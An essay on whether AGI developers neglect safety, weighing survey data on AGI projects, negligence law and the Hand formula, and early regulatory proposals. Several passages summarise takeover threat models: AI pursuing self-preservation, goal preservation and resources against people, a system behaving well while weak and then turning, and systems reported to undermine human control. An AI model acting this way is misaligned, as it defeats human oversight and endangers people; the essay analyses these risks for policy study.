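# Neglect of safety among developers of artificial general intelligence, and the assumption that some will be careless

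## AGI projects and the claim that some developers are careless

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can reason across a wide range of domains, as the human mind does. For most of the field's history, AI systems were narrow. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, could do little else. General systems were an early aim of AI research, though, and a minority of groups kept working towards them. People who write about AI policy have often assumed that some of these groups would continue without enough regard for the danger. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, call this a common assumption of the earlier literature, and their survey of 72 projects let them check it against real developers. Many proposals for regulation, treaties and monitoring rely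 on the assumption, so it matters whether it is true, and of which developers.

### What AGI and an AGI project are

Fitzgerald and colleagues define AGI by its generality and do not specify a level of ability. They distinguish it from human-level AI, whose intelligence is comparable to a person's, and from superintelligence, which far exceeds it. Other definitions do specify a level of ability. Everitt, Lea and Hutter, in *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), require a system to equal or exceed human intelligence in a wide variety of cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and propose to measure both with the test batteries that psychologists use on people. OpenAI's 2018 charter uses an economic standard, defining AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically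 valuable work. 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, contrasts this with the approach of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which prefers the term "powerful AI" and ties the idea to risk.

These differences became a public matter in September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. The company's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era", but when one of them asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a press report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society, the researchers' own association, replied in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Astra's results at release could support either side of the argument. It scored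 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which is closer to ordinary office work.

Part of the confusion comes from treating generality and capability as a single scale. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (systems that learn to predict the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate. Someone who cares only about generality can say that AGI arrived years ago. Arguments about catastrophe need AI that is both general and highly capable, but they do not need an exact line at which AGI begins. The same combination is what matters for the claim about careless developers.

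An AGI project is a group that says it is building AGI, or that does research and development towards it. Fitzgerald and colleagues counted a project as active if it had shown public activity in the previous three years, such as publishing a paper or updating its website. They excluded 39 groups that advertised an interest in AGI but showed little or no work on it. They also excluded groups that worked only on deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks, unless those groups explicitly said that AGI was their aim. There were too many deep-learning groups to examine individually, and researchers disagreed about whether deep learning could lead to AGI.

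### Why a badly built AGI could cause a catastrophe

The usual argument, which Everitt and colleagues collect from earlier writers, begins with the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a system does not acquire good aims merely by becoming more capable. But some intermediate aims help with nearly every final goal, namely staying in operation, keeping the goal unchanged, gaining resources and improving oneself. A system that pursued these for the sake of a goal people do not share would come into conflict with people, and the more capable side usually wins such conflicts. Fitzgerald and colleagues describe a model by Barrett and Baum in which a superintelligent AI causes a catastrophe only if six conditions all hold: superintelligence is possible; someone creates the AI from which it grows; attempts to contain it fail; people fail to give it safe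 goals; it does not arrive at safe goals by itself; and nothing deters it. A developer's care has most effect on containment and goals, which is why carelessness there looks so dangerous.

Some researchers reject the argument because they think ordinary diligence is enough to teach AI safe goals. Others think that AI will never outsmart humanity, or that the prospect is too remote to deserve attention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control extremely costly or impossible. It found that experts disagreed widely about how likely this was, and judged that AI systems at the time showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but below the level that loss of control would require. By August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026)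 could cite systems that used limited abilities of this kind to undermine human control in certain scenarios. It adds that people could also cause a loss of control by deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems. The failure would then lie in the decision to release them, however well they were engineered.

### The claim and the premises it needs

Fitzgerald and colleagues write that earlier policy work pictured a community worried about unsafe AGI facing "hypothetical AGI developers who want to proceed with inadequate regard for safety or ethics". The word "hypothetical" is fair, since much of that literature argued about developers whom nobody had identified. Fitzgerald and colleagues surveyed 72 named projects and could find no public position on safety for about half of them. They concluded that their data lend "some empirical support" to the assumption that some developers will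 be careless, but they later call the same data strongly suggestive of widespread neglect. That is a stronger claim, because it is about how common careless developers are and not only whether they exist.

The existence of careless developers does not by itself show that anyone needs to restrain them. To get from one to the other, an argument needs four premises:

1. Several developers can build AGI, or will be able to.
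2. Some of them give the risk inadequate regard.
3. Those developers will continue unless something restrains them.
4. Even a few such developers are enough to matter.

Evidence on whether several developers could build AGI has improved a great deal since 2020. If only one organisation could, the problem would be limited to that organisation's conduct. But judging by test results, whatever one leading company builds, others can probably build soon afterwards, whether or not current models are AGI. In July 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester of AI models, placed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol within one point of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on its index of general performance, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, within three.

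It is harder to observe whether a developer takes the risk too lightly. That judgment depends on how large one thinks the risk is, and a survey of public material covers only what projects publish. Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledge that this can lead to errors in both directions, since a project may work on safety without mentioning it, or act recklessly while presenting itself as responsible.

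The phrase "want to proceed" implies that careless developers will continue unless restrained, a premise that is easy to overlook. A professor who has published nothing on safety may never have thought about it, and might change course after one conversation. Neglect of this kind calls for persuasion or training more than enforcement. Public silence on safety is weak evidence that a developer is determined to proceed regardless, and the survey contains some evidence against such determination. Many projects shared staff, parent organisations or research, and more than half stated that they wanted to benefit humanity. The survey presents this as a sign that cooperation on safety was possible.

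No survey of attitudes can establish whether a few careless developers are enough to matter. That depends on how much damage one badly built system could do and on whether the careful developers could contain it. Someone who thinks they could might accept the rest of the argument and still see little need for outside restraint.

### Some developers, most developers, the most capable developers

Writers on the subject switch between saying that some developers are careless, that most are, and that the most capable ones are, though each claim needs different evidence.

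One well-documented case is enough to show that some developers are careless. Evidence that most behave well does not refute this claim, and in practice almost nothing could, because a refutation would have to cover every developer, including those nobody knows about. Fitzgerald and colleagues found six projects that had been active in 2017 without any public presence at the time, and they supposed that about as many were invisible in 2020.

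A claim about most developers requires a count of all developers and a rule for what counts as one. The result depends on both. Including a few dozen more hobby projects can greatly change the percentage of developers who are careless while barely changing the danger.

A percentage is of little use for assessing the most capable developers. That requires close study of a few organisations, which someone must first identify. Fitzgerald and colleagues considered capability more important than size but could not measure it from public statements, so they used size as a rough substitute and warned that it might mislead. They also left open the possibility that a small, underfunded group would develop AGI first by luck.

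The assumption that some developers are careless can hold at very different levels of risk, and the share of careless projects can be a poor guide to that risk. Four of the 72 projects in the 2020 survey were large. In a hypothetical case where those four were careful and the other 68 careless, 94% of projects would be careless, but the risk might still be modest. If instead one large project were careless and the other 71 projects careful, the share would fall to about 1%, yet most people who worry about AGI would find this more alarming.

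### From dozens of small projects to a few large companies

In 2017, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a research organisation, published the first survey of the field, *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, which identified 45 projects in 30 countries. Most of the increase to 72 projects in 2020 came from better searching. When Fitzgerald and colleagues applied their wider search to 2017, they found at least 70 projects for that year.

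Most of these projects were small. In 2020, 30 of them had roughly five full-time staff or fewer, and the smallest seemed to be one person's hobby. Another 23 had between about five and fifteen. Only four reached about fifty. Two were OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's London laboratory. The other two, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, were academic efforts in Lausanne to simulate the brain. Despite a careful search, the survey found no AGI projects at Alibaba, Amazon, Apple or four other large technology companies.

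By late 2026 a few very large companies whose main products are language models led the field. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the three that until recently dominated the market for the most advanced models. He says there are so few because strong models need enormous long-term spending on infrastructure, which keeps out rivals without access to capital. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic took in $17 billion in revenue and OpenAI $10 billion. Pejic thinks OpenAI's finances have already reduced the contest to Anthropic and Google, but this is a financial forecast that test results do not yet support. In early September Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second, followed by Meta, SpaceXAI, Moonshot, Z.AI and Google. In November, after Google had released its Gemini 4 series, Artificial Analysis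 again ranked an OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, second.

Of the seven companies in the September ranking, only OpenAI, Google and Meta (then Facebook) had a project on the 2020 list. Anthropic was founded in 2021. Two of the four largest projects in 2020 were brain projects in Lausanne, and neither has a successor among the leaders. The rule that left out most deep-learning groups also fits the field less well now, because language models are built with deep learning. Fitzgerald and colleagues had acknowledged that if AGI could come from deep learning, the field would look substantially different from their picture of it, with major consequences for risk and policy.

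When nobody knew which technical approach would work, it was reasonable to survey how AGI projects thought about the dangers and count each project equally. But the share of projects that are careless can differ from the chance that a careless project builds AGI first. Suppose that one of n projects will build AGI first, that project i has probability pᵢ of being the one, and that cᵢ is 1 if the project is careless and 0 if it is careful. A survey that could observe carelessness directly would report the plain average, (1/n) Σ cᵢ, while the chance that the first AGI comes from a careless project is Σ pᵢcᵢ. The two are equal when every project has the same chance of success, or when carelessness and the chance of success are uncorrelated. Equal weights were a defensible guess in 2020, when the probabilities were so unclear, but in 2026 a handful of companies account for most of the probability,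 and a percentage that counts a hobbyist and Anthropic as one project each is a very poor measure of the risk.

Smaller developers are still part of the problem, because being first is decisive only if the first AGI settles matters for everyone who comes after. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* put the new models of SpaceXAI and Meta just months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and described Moonshot as closing the gap. At that distance, a careless company in fourth or fifth place could match today's leading models by next year.

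## What counts as inadequate regard for risk

A developer shows inadequate regard for risk when it takes less care than the risk calls for. This definition is about conduct, so it can cover a company whose staff worry about AGI every day and exclude a hobbyist who has never thought about the subject, if his project poses no real danger. Applying it requires some idea of how large the risk is and which precautions would reduce it, and people disagree about both. The reason a developer takes too little care also matters, because it affects what might change its behaviour.

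### Five states that "careless" covers

Writers call developers careless in at least five different situations:

- The developer has never considered the risk. Persuasion may be enough.
- The developer has considered the risk and concluded that it is unreal or negligible. Only a better argument or new evidence is likely to help.
- The developer accepts that the risk is real but does nothing, perhaps because it expects someone else to deal with it.
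- The developer accepts the risk and knowingly trades safety for speed or profit. It needs no persuading that the danger exists, so its incentives would have to change.
- The developer takes precautions, but they fall short of what is needed. It may sincerely believe that it is doing enough.

A single company can be in several of these states at once. Its founder may fear catastrophe while a product manager thinks the fear is silly and the safety team is too small for its job. The premise that careless developers will continue unless restrained best fits developers who knowingly trade safety for other gains, and it least fits those who have never considered the risk.

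### Negligence and recklessness

Courts have long distinguished people who fail to notice a danger from people who notice it and go ahead. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, a person is reckless if he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk", and negligent if he should be aware of such a risk but is not. Both require a gross deviation from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would act. The threshold is lower in civil cases, which are usually about compensation. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law quoted in H2O's *Breach of Duty*, defines negligence as a failure to exercise reasonable care.

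On these definitions, a developer that has never considered the risk, or sincerely believes it isn't real, can be negligent but not reckless. A developer that believes the risk is real but does nothing, or sacrifices safety for other goals, may be reckless if the risk is both substantial and unjustifiable. Inadequate precautions are usually negligent rather than reckless, unless the developer knows they are inadequate. Real cases are harder to classify, and Rapp complains in *The Wreckage of Recklessness* that courts have never applied the key elements of recklessness consistently.

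An English case of 1837 shows how hard it can be to tell what someone believed. A man stacked hay near his neighbour's property, and the neighbour warned him that it might catch fire. He answered that "he would chance it", according to H2O's *Vaughan v. Menlove*, but after the fire he maintained in court that the stack had carried no risk. His answer suggests that he knowingly took a risk, although his defence sounds like honest disbelief. His lawyers argued, as the report of *Vaughan v. Menlove* records, that the jury should have considered only whether he had acted to the best of his judgment. Chief Justice Tindal disagreed. In a passage quoted by the legal research site Counsel Stack, he held everyone to the caution that "a man of ordinary prudence would observe", so the man was liable whether or not he had believed in the danger.

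### The Hand formula

How much caution is enough? The best-known answer comes from a case about a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbour, struck a tanker's propeller and sank with her cargo of flour. Her attendant had been away for 21 hours, and had he been aboard he could have called nearby tugs to keep her afloat. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability P that the barge would break away, the loss L if she did, and the burden B of adequate precautions. Omitting a precaution is negligent if

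B < P × L.

Since few precautions remove a risk entirely, P is best read as the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of the loss.

To apply the formula to AGI, suppose that a precaution costs $2 billion and guards against a catastrophe that would cost $100 trillion (both figures are invented). If the precaution lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 10,000, it is worth $10 billion and the developer should take it. If it lowers the probability by only 1 in 10 million, it is worth $10 million and the developer should not. The break-even point is a reduction of 1 in 50,000. Two developers who agree on the price and the loss could both reason correctly and still reach opposite conclusions, because they disagree about how much the precaution lowers the probability.

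There is no record of AGI catastrophes from which to estimate P, whereas harbour masters had seen many barges break loose. *Operational Agency* (2026) suggests that an AI system's own internal risk assessments could supply P and L in court. That may work for ordinary accidents, but for an unprecedented catastrophe such an assessment would be another disputed estimate.

A developer can also know the probability but take too little care, because most of the loss would fall on other people. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), imagines a company with assets of $5 billion whose model could do $200 billion of damage. A basic safety regime costs $10 million and lowers the risk from 2% to 1%. An advanced one costs $50 million and lowers it to 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and lowers it to 0.1%. Moving from the advanced regime to the comprehensive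 one costs another $150 million and prevents $800 million of expected damage, so it easily passes Hand's test. But the company cannot lose more than its $5 billion, so the same step reduces its own expected loss by only $20 million. If it counted only its own losses, it would stop at the basic regime.

Some critics object to adding up losses across people at all. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* calls the ethics of this aggregation controversial and proposes comparing individuals in pairs, starting with the person who bears the heaviest burden and the person who faces the largest expected loss. This would matter a great deal for AGI, because L is so large mainly due to the number of possible victims.

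There is also a dispute about whether declining to build counts as a precaution. According to Ramakrishnan, the law professor Gabriel Weil holds that negligence law covers how carefully someone carries out an activity, not the decision to engage in it. On Weil's view, if current science cannot predict or prevent some AI failures, a court cannot identify a precaution that the developer omitted. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be a lack of care. He cites a Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug it knows, or should know, to be too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan's reading suits the definition here better, because on Weil's view a developer that did everything possible to secure a system nobody can make safe would count as careful. On Ramakrishnan's reading, the burden B of not building includes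 the benefits the public would lose, which may be very large.

### Four hard cases

The first case is a professor who builds a small cognitive architecture, a computational model of the overall structure of a mind. Fitzgerald and colleagues found a cluster of academic projects that aimed at knowledge and did nothing about safety, many of them funded by military research agencies. If such a project has almost no chance of producing AGI, expensive precautions fail Hand's test and the professor is not careless for omitting them. Cheap precautions are harder to dismiss. With $100 trillion at stake, spending $1,000 on an afternoon's thought about safety is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by 1 in 100 billion. Nobody can estimate a probability that small, so the calculation is little help here. It seems fair to expect the professor to give safety some thought but spend very little money on it.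 A university board that reviews risky research, which Fitzgerald and colleagues suggest, would be a proportionate precaution.

Researchers who have studied the risk and sincerely think it unreal are harder to classify. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) collected such people's published reasons. Many thought AGI was remote, including the computer scientists Gordon Bell and Gordon Moore and the cognitive scientists Douglas Hofstadter and Steven Pinker. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann argued that ethical concern is scarce and that people should not waste it on unlikely futures. Other writers expected AGI but no catastrophe. Bryson thought its dangers would be no worse than those of other technologies. Whitby pointed out that the most intelligent people have not consistently gained the most authority, and saw no particular reason why an AGI would want to act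 against humans.

Some writers also denied that machines could ever far surpass people. McDermott knew of no good example of an algorithm that could be improved indefinitely. Deutsch argued that human minds are already universal reasoners, so computers can at best speed up the experimental testing of theories. Heylighen expected the combined intelligence of many minds to outmatch any single machine.

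People can hold these views in good faith. Sotala and Yampolskiy allowed that doing nothing could be reasonable if AGI was extremely unlikely in the near term, if it was too early for precautions to work, or if precautions cost too much. Each of these conditions would make a precaution fail Hand's test. But they doubted that the conditions held, and compared AGI with asteroid impacts. People think asteroid defence is worth studying even though a pessimistic estimate puts the chance of a civilisation-threatening impact in the next hundred years at about 0.1%. Sotala and Yampolskiy considered AGI much more likely within the same period.

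The argument that AGI is remote has weakened the most, now that people dispute whether it has already arrived. The argument about motives is weaker too, since the Singapore Consensus could cite systems that had undermined human control in certain scenarios. Doubts about superintelligence remain more credible, but AGIs no cleverer than people could still become dangerous if someone copied them cheaply in huge numbers. A sincere sceptic is not reckless, but he is negligent if no reasonable person who knew the evidence could still put the probability so low. In 2026 such a low estimate is hard to defend for someone who trains the most capable models, and even if he could defend it, he would still have a duty to take inexpensive precautions.

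Suppose the head of a company puts the chance of human extinction from AGI at 10% and builds it anyway. He is aware of the risk, so whether he is reckless depends on whether it is justified. He may say that the benefits are enormous, or that others will build AGI if he does not. If the second claim is true, his staying out would lower the risk only slightly. But that defends only his decision to build, not a failure to take precautions while building, and his own estimate makes such precautions hard to refuse. Even if extinction counts as a loss of only $100 trillion, the $2 billion precaution is worth buying if it lowers the risk from 10% to 9.998%. A developer who sincerely gives such a high estimate should therefore buy almost every precaution that works.

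The last case is a developer who enters the field to make it safer. The *Model Penal Code* takes the purpose of the conduct into account, and its drafters used a surgeon as their example. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* quotes their view that taking even a substantial risk need not be reckless if the purpose is proper. The comparison is imperfect because surgeons normally ask their patients first, whereas nobody has asked the public. A good purpose also justifies only the risks it requires, so a company's motives do not make it careful if its presence does not in fact lower the total risk or if it skips precautions it could afford.

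### Whose standard should apply

If developers were judged by their own estimates of the risk, none who sincerely saw no danger could be careless, a result Tindal refused to accept. Industry custom is not a reliable standard either. In March 1928 two tugs lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. Neither carried a radio receiver that could have warned the crew in time to seek shelter. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) notes that going without one was common practice. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Hand still held the tugs liable, writing that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged". Later courts still cite that line, as Syfert's *The Tj Hooper* shows.

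A better standard is the care that a reasonable person would take after reading the published evidence. Reasonable people who have read it still disagree about the probability of harm, so the standard will not settle every case. It works well for precautions that impose little burden, such as assessing a model's risks before release, because they pass Hand's test across a very wide range of probabilities. It works less well for more burdensome precautions, such as halting development for a year, because the result depends on whose estimate of the probability one accepts.

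*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reports a survey of experts from AGI companies, universities and civil society. Of the 92 experts invited, 51 replied between 26 April and 8 May 2023. They rated 50 statements about what AGI companies should do, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The average rating was 1.39, and on average 85.2% of respondents agreed with a statement. Agreement reached 98% for risk assessment before release, tests for dangerous capabilities, third-party audits, restrictions on how people may use a model, and red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave. The least popular statement, that companies should notify one another before releasing powerful models, still averaged 0.4.

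This is strong evidence that experts in the field regarded certain precautions as basic, but little evidence of how much of each is enough. Schuett and colleagues suspect that abstract wording raised agreement. For instance, the statement that a company should pause development if it detects "sufficiently dangerous capabilities" averaged 1.6. Two people can both endorse that statement and still disagree, for every actual model, about whether its capabilities are dangerous enough. The sample was also small and leaned towards people who already worked on AGI safety and governance. Schuett and colleagues suggest that future surveys include experts from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

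The 25 respondents who worked for the companies the list was about agreed with the statements more than the others did, averaging 1.54 against 1.16 for academics and 1.36 for civil society. A company that omits one of these practices therefore cannot easily claim that only outsiders thought it necessary. At the time, Schuett and colleagues could find no public sign that the companies had a chief risk officer, a board risk committee or an internal audit team, all of which the respondents favoured.

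Since then some of these expectations have become law. California requires developers of the most advanced models to adopt safety frameworks and report incidents, and New York has enacted a similar statute. The California legislature also stated that collective safety depends partly on developers taking due care in proportion to the foreseeable risks. The European Union's AI Act puts obligations on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has it. None of these laws sets a numerical limit on the acceptable risk of catastrophe. Kierans and colleagues think that American courts may also consider voluntary standards, such as the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, when deciding what practice is reasonable. The first lawsuits over today's general-purpose models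 mostly concern harm to individual users, so courts have had little opportunity to define reasonable care against a catastrophe.

Some reformers want to avoid relying on that judgment. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a proposal for model legislation from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes, on the grounds that the most powerful companies cannot be trusted to take reasonable care. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* compares advanced AI to blasting with dynamite, which remains seriously risky however careful everyone is. Under strict liability, a court could order compensation without estimating B or P. But the developer would still need those estimates to choose precautions, as would anyone judging its care before a disaster.

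Ramakrishnan sees a further problem that strict liability would not remove. A company that investigates the dangers of its models creates evidence that a plaintiff can later use to show that it knew of them, which can expose it to punitive damages. The prospect of being sued therefore gives developers a reason not to look for risks, or not to record what they find, so Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or independent experts to check, before any harm occurs, that developers are investigating the risks properly.

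## How policy writing came to assume careless developers

Most proposals for controlling AGI predate the first survey of AGI projects, which Baum published in 2017. Over the previous seventeen years, other writers had recommended bans, agencies, review boards, treaties and surveillance for developers whom they had largely imagined. Fitzgerald and colleagues admit that this work was mostly theoretical and took little account of the AGI research then under way. The writers imagined very different kinds of developers, and each writer's remedy depended on the kind they had in mind.

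Sotala and Yampolskiy sorted the social proposals they found into five groups: doing nothing, integrating AGIs into society, regulating research, enhancing people so they can keep up, and relinquishing the technology. Careless developers matter most to regulation and relinquishment, because both are meant to stop people who would otherwise go ahead.

### Abandon the research or regulate it

In April 2000 *Wired* magazine published *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay by Joy (2000), the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Joy argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were more dangerous than nuclear weapons in two respects. Their products could copy themselves, and small groups could make them without rare materials or large facilities.

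Joy worried mostly about developers like himself. He thought money and global competition drove them on despite clear dangers, and that they hardly considered what it would be like to live with the results. He had designed microprocessors, and wrote that he might be making tools for the technology that would replace humanity. When he pressed people who knew about the dangers, they told him that none of this was new. "Knowing is not a rationale for not acting," he replied. He was describing developers who accept the risk and do nothing about it. He also feared "extreme individuals" who would use the technology to kill on purpose rather than through carelessness.

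Joy's main evidence was the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. The physicists had started because they feared Hitler would get the bomb first, yet they carried on after Germany surrendered. Their leader, Robert Oppenheimer, argued that the future United Nations ought to know about atomic weapons, but Joy suspected that the project had too much momentum to stop. The physicists also went ahead with the first test despite an early calculation that it might set fire to the atmosphere. A revised calculation put the chance at three in a million. The example is less damning than Joy makes it, since the scientists did check the danger, and Oppenheimer arranged for a possible evacuation of part of New Mexico. It is also a single wartime project, so it is weak evidence of how often researchers behave this way.

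Joy concluded that the only realistic course was "to limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous". Fitzgerald and colleagues summarise this as abandoning AGI research in general, but Sotala and Yampolskiy are closer to his wording when they say he wanted to give up at least some of it. Joy expected verification to resemble biological weapons inspections, but on a far larger scale. He also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt something like the Hippocratic oath and to report violations even at high personal cost, so his plan needs conscientious people inside the careless organisations.

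Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, preferred regulation. Hibbard (2002) argued in *Public Education and Control* that intelligent machines would serve everyone's happiness only if the public understood the issues and took control of the machines' design. He described AI developers more fully a year later, in a mailing-list argument with supporters of the Singularity Institute, which worked on making AI friendly to people. In *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) expected wealthy and powerful institutions to have motives for building unsafe AI. Even well-meaning ones, he wrote, "may fatally compromise safety for mildly selfish motives". He put the probability of unsafe AI without regulation close to 1. He offered no data for that figure, but the developers he described are the most believable in the early literature because they are neither malicious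 nor ignorant.

Hibbard also answered objections that people still raise. If officials could not understand a design, the designers would have to satisfy them that it was safe, as with any dangerous technology. Rules might slow law-abiding projects and let outlaw projects overtake them, but outlaws would have to hide their computers and staff, which would slow them too. The government could also pay for a safe project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He had no good answer for countries that refused to regulate, and could only hope that richer democracies would build the machines first. He expected a breakthrough to be decades away and thought regulation would do harm before then. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) called for a political movement to regulate the machines' motives.

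James Hughes, who taught public policy at Trinity College in Connecticut, shared the fear but thought a ban hopeless. In *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (Hughes, 2007), he argued that governments would not give up technologies that could cure diseases, and that they would need the same research to defend themselves against anyone who broke the ban. He considered voluntary codes of ethics a welcome first step but inadequate. He wrote that the principal threats came from "secretive military research programs and non-state actors hidden in closed regimes", rather than from openly conducted science.

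He therefore wanted transnational agencies that could inspect laboratories, with penalties ranging from economic sanctions to military force. He thought the idea of a facility was irrelevant to AI, so monitoring would have to run through the world's computer networks. That view holds up poorly now that the strongest models need enormous spending on infrastructure.

Hughes had better evidence than the others because he cited what governments had done. The Soviet Union and several other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded their weapons programmes. Neither the United States nor Russia would accept anytime, anywhere inspections of nuclear sites. He was also fairer to the Manhattan Project, noting that its scientists had shown before the test that the atmosphere could not catch fire. But his examples apply to AGI only if governments pursue it as they pursued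 weapons. In 2020 Fitzgerald and colleagues could identify military connections at only nine of 72 projects, mostly for basic research. They found no large government project, though their survey of public sources would be unlikely to find a secret one.

### Rival states, universities and secret projects

Carl Shulman's *Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions* (2009) was about competition between states, which he worried would pursue AGI for "unchallenged economic and military dominance" (quoted by Fitzgerald and colleagues). A government in that position may understand the danger and still hurry because it expects its rival to hurry.

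Shulman thought that AI might make arms control easier. Early systems could search the results of mass surveillance for forbidden projects. In later work he suggested that machines could serve as inspectors that report only treaty violations, which would protect state secrets. He also thought AGI might be destabilising enough to make leaders cooperate more than usual. Sotala and Yampolskiy cited two counterarguments. Gubrud expected automation to make countries more self-reliant and cooperation harder. Miller thought that the mere possibility of a rival nearing AGI could provoke a nuclear first strike.

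Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox wrote *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2013) with a university researcher in mind, one whose project may be more dangerous than he realises. Review boards already examine medical and social research on human subjects, and they wanted similar boards for AGI. As Sotala and Yampolskiy describe the plan, a board could supervise a project, limit its funding, or ban all or part of it, while encouraging work on safety. The plan fits universities well, but companies have no comparable tradition of submitting research for approval.

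In 2013 Grant Wilson proposed an international treaty because developers could avoid one country's restrictions on dangerous research by moving to another. Sotala and Yampolskiy call it possibly the most detailed plan for regulating AGI up to that time. A body of experts would decide whether a line of research justified a "reasonable level of concern". If it did, states would have to regulate the research or temporarily prohibit it. The experts would not need to know whether any developer was careless, because they would be judging the research itself. The treaty would also provide for ethical oversight of researchers, monitoring of abuses and oversight of scientific publications.

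Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these worries to a much larger audience. In one of its scenarios, developers test their systems, take precautions and sincerely believe those precautions are sufficient. The systems behave better as they become more intelligent, so critics who predicted disaster look foolish. Then a system that had behaved well only while it was weak starts behaving badly. Bostrom also feared competition between projects, and he called for international control of AGI research, possibly under the United Nations. In 2017 he added that publishing code openly could make matters worse by giving every competitor the same starting point.

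Daniel Dewey, in *Long-Term Strategies for Ending Existential Risk from Fast Takeoff* (2015), asked what would be necessary if an AI could improve itself too quickly for anyone to intervene. In that case, stopping most dangerous projects would not be enough. The options he considered included international coordination and a safe, powerful AI that could prevent dangerous ones. Because a rogue project might work in secret, he joined Hughes and Shulman in proposing worldwide surveillance. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought this ethically problematic and politically unlikely. They also questioned how much surveillance was necessary, since advanced research usually takes large investments that lighter monitoring might detect.

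Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, brought the literature back to ordinary legislation with *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016). The paper describes developers who are hard for regulators to detect, because a few people in different places can assemble a system from parts that others have made. His case for regulation did not depend on their being unusually reckless. He proposed a federal agency that would certify AI systems as safe. Makers of certified systems would face limited liability, while those who sold uncertified ones would be strictly liable for harm. According to Fitzgerald and colleagues, he preferred national to state regulation and thought it could prepare the way for a treaty. American states have since acted before the federal government.

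### A prediction, a worst case and a description

A writer who mentions careless developers may be predicting that they will appear, preparing for them in case they do, or describing people already at work. An essay often does more than one of these, but each needs a different kind of support.

Hibbard predicted that some powerful institutions would cut corners, given their motives. Shulman made a similar prediction about states. Someone who doubts these predictions can examine the incentives and check whether organisations under similar pressure have cut corners. A survey of current developers is only indirect evidence, because the careless ones may not exist yet.

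Dewey was planning for a worst case. A government could prepare for a rogue AGI project without believing that one exists, just as airports screen every passenger without claiming that the typical passenger carries a bomb. The argument requires only a small probability of a very large loss. But the Hand formula also includes the burden of the precaution, which would be enormous for permanent surveillance of the world's computers. Such surveillance becomes harder to justify as the chance of finding a rogue project gets smaller.

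Joy was describing his colleagues. Using the assumption as a description is the use that a survey can test most directly, and the one that can be unfair to real people if it is wrong. A writer can avoid the test by changing the claim. He describes developers as careless, says when challenged that it is only prudent to prepare for the worst, and then recommends measures that would make sense only if the description were true.

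None of the three uses had much evidence to support it. Joy relied on the atomic bomb and on conversations with friends, and Hughes on arms control. Fitzgerald and colleagues mention a 2011 study in which Baum and others asked AGI experts whether companies, open-source communities or the American military would be the best developers, and the experts disagreed. That study treated the character of developers as an open question. So does *Advanced AI governance*, a later literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, which says researchers need to study the "distribution and disposition" of those who will first deploy advanced AI. It adds that different views on such matters underlie different plans of action.

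If every developer took reasonable care, surveillance would find no rogue projects, and no one would face Hughes's sanctions. Wilson's treaty would no longer need to stop developers from moving abroad to escape the rules. Joy's warning would still matter, but there would be little need for his inspectors, because if AGI were too dangerous to build, careful developers would see the evidence and stop without being forced.

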